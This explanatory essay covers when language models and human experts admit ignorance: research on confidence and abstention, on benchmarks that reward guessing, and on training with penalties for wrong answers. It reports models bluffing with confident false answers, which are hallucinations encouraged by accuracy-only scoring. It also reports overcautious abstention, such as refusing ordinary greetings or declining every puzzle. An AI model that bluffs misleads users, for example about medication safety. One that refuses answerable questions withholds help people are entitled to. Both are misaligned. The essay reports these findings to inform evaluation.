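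Researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain. They measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose, rescaled using other questions to match how often it was right. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. When GPT-4o's confidence in the first round was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain in the second. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, or its topic and wording, did.

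However, abstaining did not make GPT-4o's answers much more accurate. Without the fifth option, it got 63.7% of the questions right. With it, the model abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. For every 100 questions, it gave up about 34 right answers to avoid about 23 wrong ones, and the accuracy of the remaining answers rose only to 69.1%. The model abstained this often partly because it was told to play safe and that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them had one. Still, a model can abstain far too often even when its abstentions follow its confidence.

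To test whether the correlation between confidence and abstention was causal, Kumaran and colleagues intervened inside another model, Gemma 3 27B. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations from 25 questions on which the model was confident and subtracted the average from 25 on which it was not. They then added this difference to the activations on new questions to push the model towards higher confidence, or subtracted it to push the model towards lower confidence.

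Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something like confidence drives abstention. But the researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstention option, so they may have partly captured a mere tendency to abstain.

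Such a tendency does seem to exist. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar intervention that strengthened a pattern of activations linked to abstaining. On three sets of questions where abstaining was appropriate, models then abstained 88–98% of the time. But they also abstained on 64–90% of ordinary conversational openers, up from 8–14%. When asked what was up, for example, one model replied that there was no earlier conversation or context, although it didn't lack any knowledge it needed to answer.

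In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a mechanism that makes the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer. A group of internal features is active by default and leads the model to say it can't answer. When the model recognises a name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress this group and the model answers. With an unfamiliar name, the group stays active. When the researchers artificially switched it off, the model claimed that a man it knew nothing about was a chess player.

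The same thing can happen without any intervention if a name is familiar but the fact in question isn't. Recognizing the name switches off the default, and the model makes up an answer. If other chatbots work this way, the man should worry more about obscure questions on well-known drugs, which may include his blood thinner, than about drugs his chatbot has never encountered.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found nearly the opposite order of events in ten small models from other developers. Before a model produced its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. Early parts of the network strengthened the tendency to answer, and later parts weakened it, often by too little. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though their internal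 signals separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance.

So a model may fail to abstain even when it has an internal sign that it should. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which detected that a problem was unsolvable but did not state this in their answers. Using the signal better could help in such cases without giving the model new knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to read the relevant parts of each network, and its decisions about when to answer were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own. It also cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

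*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that doubt about an answer and recognition that a question has no answer depend on different signals. A chatbot that recognizes invented drugs may therefore still make up the half-life of a real one, so a test needs to include both kinds of question.

### How the wording of a conversation changes abstention

People usually follow up on a chatbot's answers, suggest their own and push back. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, studied how this affects four openly available models. They took questions that each model had answered wrongly and asked them again along with documents that were on topic but did not contain the answer, so abstaining was usually the best reply.

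In some versions of the conversation, the model's wrong answer appeared as its own earlier statement ("The answer is ..."). In others, the user claimed to be certain of that answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows how much each version changed the abstention rate, compared with a version that didn't mention the wrong answer.

| Model | After its own confident answer | After the user insisted |
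|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 31.9 points lower | 1.5 points lower |
| gpt-oss | 6.7 points lower | 41.3 points higher |
| Qwen3.5 | Not listed here | 21.1 points higher |

The fourth model, Nemotron, almost never abstained in any version. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when nothing suggested an answer. When those questions came after its own confident statement of a wrong answer, it repeated that answer on 160 of them. A chatbot that has bluffed may therefore be less likely to admit ignorance later in the same conversation.

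It is less clear why insistence raised abstention. The user applied pressure but also asked the model to confirm the claim, and a reply that it could not do so counted as abstaining. Pagadala and colleagues could not separate the effect of the pressure from that of the request, and they chose this analysis only after seeing their main results. When the documents did contain the answer, insistence lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4%, partly because the model abstained on questions it had answered correctly without the pressure.

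Models only roughly follow instructions to abstain below a certain level of confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues set such thresholds, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it abstained more often than they had asked. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time even when the threshold was about 46%. The same instructions had little effect on Gemma until the researchers rephrased them.

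### Running a test

A buyer choosing a chatbot for a pharmacy, for example, can test how well its "I don't know" answers match what it doesn't know, without access to its internal workings.

1. Write questions with known answers from the field, including some about obscure details of well-known drugs. Look up every answer first. Prefer questions with many possible answers, which are hard to guess.
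2. Add questions that have answers but are probably beyond the chatbot's knowledge, such as which supplier the pharmacy used for a certain product last year.
3. Add questions with no answer. Some can ask what an invented drug does, and others can leave out a patient's weight or rest on a false premise.
4. Ask each question in a new conversation, in the words that customers would use, and with web search on or off as it will be in practice. Don't suggest an answer.
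5. Sort the replies into right, wrong and declined. Set policy refusals aside. Count a reply that asks for the missing weight as declined.
6. Go back to the declined questions that do have answers, and tell the chatbot to give its best guess. If a guess is right, the chatbot could probably have answered.

The last step resembles how Kumaran and colleagues questioned GPT-4o with and without the option to abstain. Without this step, the buyer can't tell a justified abstention from an unnecessary one.

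Suppose that the buyer asks 100 questions and gets these results.

| Type of question | Asked | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined, then guessed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers from the field | 50 | 38 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Probably beyond its knowledge | 20 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| No answer exists | 30 | – | 6 | 24 | – |

The chatbot could answer 46 questions, counting the 40 it got right at once and the 6 it declined but later guessed right. Its rate of excess abstention is therefore 6/46, or 13%. It should have declined the other 54 but answered 15 of them (4 + 5 + 6), so its rate of false answers is 15/54, or 28%.

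The chatbot said "I don't know" to 72% of the questions it should have declined and to 13% of those it could have answered correctly. It was therefore about five and a half times as likely to say so when it lacked the answer, which makes the admission useful but imperfect evidence of ignorance. Abstaining also raised the accuracy of the answers it gave. Of the 70 questions that had answers, it answered 49 and got 40 right (82%). If it had answered all 70, it would have got 46 right (66%).

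A buyer without time for the second round can use Sinha and McDonald's simpler rates. The chatbot declined 8 of the 50 questions from the field (16%) and answered 6 of the 30 that had no answer (20%). The 16% probably overstates how often the chatbot declined unnecessarily, since it guessed wrong on 3 of those 8 questions when pressed.

A test this small gives only rough figures. If a chatbot gives false answers to 6 of 30 unanswerable questions, its true rate of false answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. A second chatbot that gave 3 false answers to the same questions might be no better.

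A chatbot that makes no errors in a short test may still have a substantial error rate. If its true error rate were 10%, the chance of no errors in 30 answers would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, so a perfect score on 30 answers doesn't rule out an error rate near 10%. As a rule of thumb, after n answers with no errors, the buyer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Getting that limit down to 1% would take about 300 answers in a row without an error.

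These calculations also assume that the test questions resemble those that customers will ask. Good results on a hundred questions about antibiotics would reveal little about how well the adviser answers questions about blood thinners. The buyer should keep the test questions private and repeat the test after each major update.

The man can't write a hundred questions tonight, but he could make up a drug name and ask whether the drug is safe with his blood thinner. Suppose that careful chatbots decline to answer such a question 95% of the time and bluffers decline half the time. If his chatbot said the invented drug was safe, the odds that it was a bluffer would rise tenfold. If it said it didn't know of the drug, the odds that it was careful would less than double.

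## Checking what the adviser is rewarded for

A chatbot may have an internal sign that it lacks an answer and still give one. People do this too, often because they expect to look worse for admitting ignorance than for guessing. When the basketball executive Daryl Morey interviewed for a job at the consulting firm McKinsey, the interviewers told him he was not certain enough of his opinions. He said that was because he wasn't certain. They replied that clients were paying half a million dollars a year, so he had to be sure. Backus and Little (2018) use this story in *I Don't Know* to introduce a general problem. If an adviser is penalized no more for a wrong answer than for saying "I don't know", the adviser has every reason to guess.

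### Why experts hide their ignorance

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) examines when experts who care about their reputation will admit ignorance. In its example, the head of an environmental agency must decide how strictly to regulate a chemical and asks an expert whether it is harmful. She then judges how competent he is, and he cares mainly about that judgment. Economists call this reputational cheap talk. The talk is "cheap" because giving one answer takes the expert no more money or effort than giving another.

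Experts are either good or bad, and each knows which he is. Questions are either answerable or unanswerable. A question is unanswerable if the best available evidence does not settle it, even if the answer comes out later, as with a close election.

| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Good expert | Learns the answer | Learns that the evidence does not settle it |
| Bad expert | Learns nothing | Learns nothing |

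An expert who has no answer may be bad, or he may be good and facing an unanswerable question. Only a good expert can tell whether the question was answerable.

Suppose 60% of experts are good, 30% of questions are answerable, and the chemical is as likely to be harmful as not. In 100 consultations, 18 experts will know the answer, all of them good. Of the 82 who don't know, 42 are good and 40 are bad. If everyone were honest, an answer would make the agency head certain that her expert was good. An "I don't know" would lower her confidence in him from 60% to 51% (42 out of 82).

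### How different checks change what experts say

This honesty can't last if the agency head never finds out anything more, because an expert who doesn't know could say "harmful" and pass for someone who is certainly good. Backus and Little also assume that experts with exactly the same incentives behave the same way. When nobody checks anything and experts care only about their reputation, they all have the same incentives whatever they know, so their answers have no connection with the facts and the agency head learns nothing from them. If experts with the same incentives could behave differently, they might sometimes admit ignorance, but complete honesty would still be impossible.

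Even if a later study will reveal whether the chemical was harmful, an expert who doesn't know will still guess. If he guesses right, the agency head becomes certain that he is good. If he guesses wrong, she learns that he didn't know, and her confidence in him is 51%, the same as if he had said "I don't know". Guessing therefore gives him an average of about 76%, halfway between 51% and 100%. This check does improve communication, because experts who know the answer now report it, but those who don't know never say so.

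This result depends on how harshly she judges a wrong guess. If she took it as proof that the expert was bad, guessing would leave him with an average of only 50%, and honesty would be slightly better for him. Backus and Little don't find this threat credible. A good expert without an answer knows no more than a bad one about whether the chemical is harmful, so he has the same reason to guess, and she can't tell from a wrong guess which he is. Real employers may be less fair-minded, and an expert who expects harsh treatment might stay honest. So might one who cares enough about the chemical to accept some damage to his reputation.

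Finally, suppose she learns whether the question was answerable, perhaps because another scientist reviews the evidence. A good expert who has no answer will admit it, because he knows she will find out that the question was unanswerable. If he says "I don't know", her opinion of him stays at 60%. If he claims to know, she will learn that he was only guessing, even if his guess happens to be right.

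The bad expert takes a risk either way, because he doesn't know what the review will find. If he says "I don't know", he has a 70% chance of ending up at 60%, because the question was unanswerable. Otherwise he is exposed, since a good expert would have had an answer. His average is 42%. If he guesses, he has a 30% chance of passing for a good expert, because the question was answerable, and is exposed otherwise. That averages only 30%, so he too does better to admit ignorance.

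In general, if a share g of experts are good and a share p of questions are answerable, everyone is honest when

(1 − p)g ≥ p, or equivalently p ≤ g / (1 + g)

If 60% of experts are good, this holds as long as no more than 37.5% of questions are answerable. The argument also works only if experts care at least slightly about the decision. Otherwise, an expert who knew that the chemical was harmful would have no reason to say "harmful" instead of "harmless", because the review covers only whether the question was answerable.

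Bad experts start to guess when more questions are answerable. The table uses Backus and Little's formulas for this check, again assuming that 60% of experts are good and that the chemical is as likely to be harmful as not.

| Answerable questions | Good experts who say "I don't know" | Bad experts who say it | Chance that someone who says it is good | Right, of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
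| 30% | 70% | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% | 76% |

In the bottom row, anyone who says "I don't know" is certainly a good expert. Most questions there have answers, so a bad expert who admitted ignorance would probably reveal that he is bad, and he prefers to bluff. The earlier point that failing to answer an easy question is a bad sign applied to sources with fixed habits, whereas these experts choose what to say and expect someone to check. In the top row, admitting ignorance counts slightly against the expert, but every answer that anyone gives is right.

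Backus and Little suggest several ways to approximate this check. An organisation can have experts review one another's work, or employ someone who knows enough about research methods to judge whether a claim could be supported. It can ask one expert for the answer and another only whether the evidence is solid. It can also pay a flat fee to an expert it doesn't expect to hire again, since he has less reputation to protect. Rewarding correct predictions encourages experts to gather information, but may make them more reluctant to admit they found none.

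The model rests on the generous assumption that good experts always recognise an unanswerable question and bad experts always know they are bad. A bad expert who sincerely thought he had the answer would give it whatever check was used.

### Testing reputation in the laboratory

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) had 94 people play a related game. A reporter drew a ball from one of two urns. Each ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core, either of which could be blue or orange. In the informative urn every shell matched its core, and in the other the shell gave no clue to the core. The reporter told an evaluator the colour of the shell, and could call an orange shell blue but not the reverse. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned.

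In one version, eight of the ten balls in each urn had blue cores. The two urns together held seven balls with orange shells, and four of these had blue cores. A reporter who drew an orange shell was more likely to match the core by saying "blue", and so did better by lying. In the other version, six of the ten balls in each urn had blue cores. Six of the nine balls with orange shells had orange cores, so a reporter who drew one could do better by being honest if evaluators expected honesty.

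Once they had some experience, reporters planned to tell the truth 37% of the time in the version where lying paid and 49% of the time in the version where honesty could pay. About 41% of the reporters mostly misreported in both versions, while about 30% were truthful in both, even where it cost them money. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a computer that took every report at face value, reporters learned to tell the truth in the version where honesty could pay.

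The human evaluators made a mistake that matters to anyone judging an adviser. They gave more weight to the accuracy of "blue" reports in the version where lying was more common. They should have given it less, because a correct "blue" is weaker evidence that reporters were well informed when they often say "blue" whatever they saw.

So concern for reputation can distort what people report even when the audience later learns the truth, as Backus and Little's model predicts. But the reporters had no way to say "I don't know", and evaluators never learned which urn the ball came from. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether checking whether a question was answerable would make people admit ignorance.

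### How tests of language models reward guessing

Developers use scores to train a language model and to choose between versions of it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that these scores encourage the model to answer confidently when it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. This works poorly for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

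Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" to such questions. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so never abstaining gives the best expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, which scores replies to real users' requests, might give an "I don't know" some credit, but less than it gives a fair answer containing false statements.

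The model is in the same position as the expert whose answers the agency head checks. Neither loses anything by guessing, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than an admission of ignorance.

A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column can be calculated from the others.

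| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although nearly four in five of o4-mini's answers were wrong. When the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. So GPT-5-mini had scored lower only because it abstained.

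In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The mathematics establishes what a test rewards, but not how much of a chatbot's bluffing comes from tests. Developers also respond to other pressures, including users who prefer a wrong answer to none. They don't have to maximise accuracy, either. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which guesses far less than an earlier Gemini model, even though it got fewer questions right.

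### The confidence at which a guess pays

A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for wrong answers. Some human exams do this, and earlier versions of the American SAT did too. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−L) = c − L(1 − c)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is more than zero. Multiplying out gives c + cL > L, so the model should answer only when

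c > L / (1 + L)

When L = 1, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. When L = 3, a wrong answer loses three times as much as a right one gains, so the threshold rises to 75%.

| Penalty L | Answer only if more than | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.6 | 0.8 |
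| 1 | 50% sure | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 20/21 threshold for the man with the tablets came from the same rule, with L = 20. AA-Omniscience's net score uses L = 1, so it still rewards answers that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, which is far too low a standard for someone asking about blood thinners.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state the penalty in their instructions, as some exams do, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. They want existing popular tests to do this too, because if only a few special tests penalized bluffing, a developer whose model abstained could lose more points on all the other tests than it gained on those few.

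The *Nature* paper includes an experiment with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44 in 100 questions to 14, but it also cut right answers from 49 to 42. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the method. But when each wrong answer loses one point, GPT-5's average score rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

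Just stating the penalty of 1 in the instructions helped all four models, and raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without double-checking. But the models remained overconfident. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they did not double-check, so they would have done better to decline every question.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, and allowed them to abstain. Even when the penalty was 100 points, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With that penalty, a model that gets ten out of 100 questions wrong loses 1,000 points and can earn at most 90 from the rest.

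The questions may explain the difference from the SimpleQA results. Models may be better at detecting that they lack information about an obscure vice president than that they have made a mistake in a calculation. The two groups also tested different models and worded the rule differently.

Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that the penalty for wrong answers has to be part of training. Developers often train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Normally a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the size of the penalty.

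They first tried it on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to work out whether each of five to seven inhabitants was a knight or a knave. The researchers trained a separate version on 80,000 puzzles for each of six penalties, then tested it on 10,000 others. With no penalty, the model got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and declined to answer about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones.

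They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard mathematics problems. The table gives approximate results per 100 problems, some of which are calculated from other figures they report.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 11 | Almost none | 89% |
| 1 | 88 | 6 | 6 | 93% |
| 10 | 63 | 3 | 34 | 96% |

The penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and hardly any of the right ones. With the penalty of 10, the model answered about two-thirds of the questions. Compared with having no penalty, this lost about 26 right answers and avoided fewer than nine wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a right one is good, but it would be annoying on homework. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off with medical questions, including those from a test they had not used in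 training.

Passing each declined question to a less cautious model recovered some of the lost coverage. On the mathematics problems, a chain of five models got 90% right with an average of only 1.58 queries per problem. It also got about 10% wrong, nearly as many as the last model in the chain, which was trained without a penalty. Without that model, the chain got about 89% right and 7% wrong.

Asking the same model again also got it to answer questions it had declined. On the island puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% right at the first attempt and declined 19.5%. When the researchers repeated each declined puzzle up to 64 times, it got 92.5% right and declined 0.5%. By these figures, about four in five of the extra answers were right, compared with about 96% of those it gave at the first attempt. Someone who keeps asking until a chatbot stops saying "I don't know"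 may therefore get a less reliable answer than the ones it gives right away.

### Whether penalties teach self-knowledge

A model could score well under such a penalty without being able to assess whether its own answers are right. For example, if long puzzles tend to lose points, it might learn to decline puzzles just because they are long.

Some of Mohamadi and colleagues' results fit this worry. With a penalty of 20, the model learned to decline every island puzzle, which guarantees a score of zero and takes no self-knowledge. They also trained a single model on mathematics with a different penalty stated in each problem. If the model could estimate its chance of being right and compare it with the threshold, it should have abstained much more at higher penalties. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points across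 the models trained separately for each penalty. But the model might have failed to use the stated penalty rather than lacked self-knowledge. Mohamadi and colleagues think the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training.

There is also evidence that the models learned something more useful than a general reluctance to answer. At one stage of training, the model with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easier puzzles. After further training, it declined only about 10% of them but still declined more than 95% of the hard ones. It could earn points only by answering, so the same reward that had made it cautious also encouraged it to answer when it would probably succeed. These results don't show whether it was judging its own chances or responding to how the puzzle looked.

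Results on unfamiliar questions are better evidence, because surface clues are less likely to carry over. The medical results carried over to a new test, though a similar one. Arora and colleagues taught restraint with mathematics problems, and it carried over imperfectly to the very different questions in AbstentionBench. Kumaran and colleagues' evidence also suggests that at least some models have a real confidence signal that training with penalties can use. A developer who uses penalties should still test the model on subjects outside its training.

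### What developers say they want

Developers also publish general rules for how their models should behave. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, which the *Nature* paper cites, OpenAI ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated. They should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than they have.

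OpenAI's ranking concerned outcomes, and implied that a wrong answer should be penalized but not by how much. A penalty of 0.1 would fit the ranking, but guessing would still be worthwhile whenever the model was more than 9% confident. Anthropic's rule is about whether a model's words match its confidence. It also treats needless doubt as a fault, but allows an answer that is unlikely to be right if the model says so.

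Users can't learn from either document how the company scored its models in training, and good rules don't guarantee good behaviour. The AA-Omniscience results showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both still guess often.

### Where the comparison with an expert breaks down

A career-minded expert and a trained model are most alike when a wrong answer is treated the same as an abstention. They become less alike once someone changes the penalty for a wrong answer. A developer can subtract as many points as it likes. The agency head has no such control, because the expert's penalty is her lower opinion of him, and she can't choose what to believe. If good and bad experts are equally likely to guess, a wrong guess gives her no grounds for thinking him bad. Checking only whether answers are right can therefore lead a language model to admit ignorance, but it can't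 do the same for Backus and Little's experts.

An expert who knows that nobody will judge him can admit what he doesn't know, which is why a flat fee may help. A language model's habits come from past training and persist when its answers are no longer scored, so telling a chatbot that it won't lose face by admitting ignorance may have little effect.

The expert knows when he is guessing, but a language model may have no usable sign that it is. If it has none, no reward can make it abstain on the right questions. Its best policy is to answer everything when the penalty for wrong answers is mild and nothing when the penalty is heavy.

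Developers can copy the check on whether a question was answerable by asking the model questions they know have no answer and rewarding it for declining them. Some tests already do this. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that there is no way to know. Such questions need to vary a good deal, or the model may learn only what they look like.

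The company that builds a chatbot may be the closest match for the career-minded expert. It knows far more than its customers do about how often the chatbot guesses, and it wants the chatbot to look competent. If buyers compare only accuracy, the company loses sales by training its chatbot to abstain, but once they also ask how many of its answers are wrong, it loses sales by letting the chatbot guess instead.

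## Interpreting hedges and stated confidence

An adviser that is unsure of an answer can give it with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", instead of bluffing or abstaining. The hearer then gets an answer and a hint about how far to believe it. The hint helps only if the adviser hedges mostly when it is likely to be wrong, and if the hearer adjusts their trust by the right amount. Psychologists studied how hearers respond to hedges from human speakers long before people could ask chatbots for advice.

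### Why people believe confident speakers

If two friends disagreed about the man's tablets, he would probably believe the one who sounded more certain. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. When people know nothing else about two speakers, they tend to assume that the more confident one is more accurate and better informed.

Trusting confident speakers often serves people well. Wixted and Wells (2017) report that, under proper testing conditions, eyewitnesses who are highly confident when they first identify a suspect are surprisingly accurate, while those with low confidence are prone to error. But a speaker can also sound certain without knowing anything, and relying on confidence gives the listener no protection against that.

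In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues tested what happens when a confident speaker makes a mistake. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness wrongly said that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

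Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. A prosecution witness who made the mistake but had admitted being uncertain was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no mistake.

In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one not. At first, participants believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the less confident one more credible.

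The reversal can be reasonable even though the mistake was about something else that day. Suppose a hearer thinks each witness is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful witness is right 98% of the time when sounding certain and 70% of the time when sounding doubtful. A careless witness is right only half the time, however certain he sounds. Both kinds sound certain equally often. Bayes' rule then gives these chances that a witness is right about the accident.

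| Witness | Before the mistake | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds certain about everything | 74% | 52% |
| Sounds doubtful about everything | 60% | 58% |

A witness who sounded certain and was wrong is 25 times as likely to be careless as careful. The ratio is less than two if the witness sounded doubtful, because careful witnesses are often wrong too when they sound doubtful.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, ran two follow-up experiments on opposing witnesses to a car accident. People believed witnesses who were well calibrated, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed. On this account, people assume that confidence is a valid sign of being right until they have evidence about the particular speaker.

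### When checking takes effort

In these experiments, people learned about the mistake without having to look for it. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) studied what people do when they have to pay to find out whether an adviser was wrong. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from five head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. At both confidence levels, some advisers were right all five times and others were wrong all five times.

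Participants could revise their estimates after hearing the advice, and accurate estimates earned them tickets for a $100 lottery. One group learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been. Another group never learned this, and a third could find out by giving up one ticket, when they could earn at most two per photograph. The table shows how far people moved, on average, from their first estimate towards the adviser's.

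| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Doubtful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% of the way | 63% of the way |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For one lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |

People who got free feedback judged advisers mainly by whether they had been right, and the overall difference between their ratings of confident and doubtful advisers could be chance. But they marked down unjustified confidence. On a five-point credibility scale, they gave advisers who were always wrong 2.39 if they were confident and 2.98 if they were doubtful. People who got no feedback rated confident advisers higher than doubtful ones, 3.54 against 3.20, and could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones.

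Fewer than half of those who could buy feedback ever did. Among people with a doubtful adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. So confidence persuaded people and made them less likely to check whether it was justified. Those who never bought feedback moved twice as far towards confident advisers as towards doubtful ones, while those who bought it moved equally far towards both. The buyers may have been more cautious to begin with.

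The man with the tablets is in much the same position as the third group. He could wait for the pharmacy to open and check the chatbot's answer there, but that would delay his dose, and a confident answer makes the wait seem unnecessary.

### Uncertain answers and unsure advisers

A pharmacist can express uncertainty in two ways. She might say she isn't sure whether two drugs interact, which describes her own knowledge. Or she might say that between one and three in every hundred patients who take both have a bleed. This doesn't tell a patient whether they will have one, but it suggests that she knows something about the risk.

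Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons distinguished an adviser's lack of confidence from uncertainty in the advice itself in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), a report of 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain over the one whose advice was certain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people didn't like it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

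Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added confidence intervals to numerical forecasts, so that an adviser gave a likely range as well as a best estimate. In all but one study, people were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it included an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant.

An adviser loses little trust by saying that an outcome is uncertain, but loses more by admitting to being unsure. This makes it tempting for advisers to present their own ignorance as a fact about the world. "There's a 60% chance that it's safe" sounds more expert than "I don't know", even if the adviser made up the 60%. Anyone given such a figure should ask where it comes from.

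People might think better of an adviser who admits being unsure if they valued the admission itself. In Scientific American's *How Humility Can Restore Trust in Expertise*, organisational behaviour researchers Benjamin Walker and Lauren Keating describe surveying 100 people, analysing about 200 Twitter posts and giving 700 people a word-sorting task. Most people saw exceptional knowledge as the mark of an expert, and only a small portion connected expertise with intellectual humility, an awareness of how little one knows.

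Walker and Keating then showed each of 200 managers one of three videos. One praised humble experts, one praised confident experts who get things done, and the third was about negotiation. After watching, the managers imagined working with a legal specialist who was open about the limits of his expertise. Those who had seen the video about humility rated him more highly as an expert than the others did. An experiment with 240 managers who judged a job application gave a similar result.

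The videos may have worked partly because they told the managers what to look for. Walker and Keating don't yet know whether such changes last. The managers also couldn't tell whether the specialist was any good, and a person who has learned to admire humility could be fooled by an adviser who only pretends to be humble.

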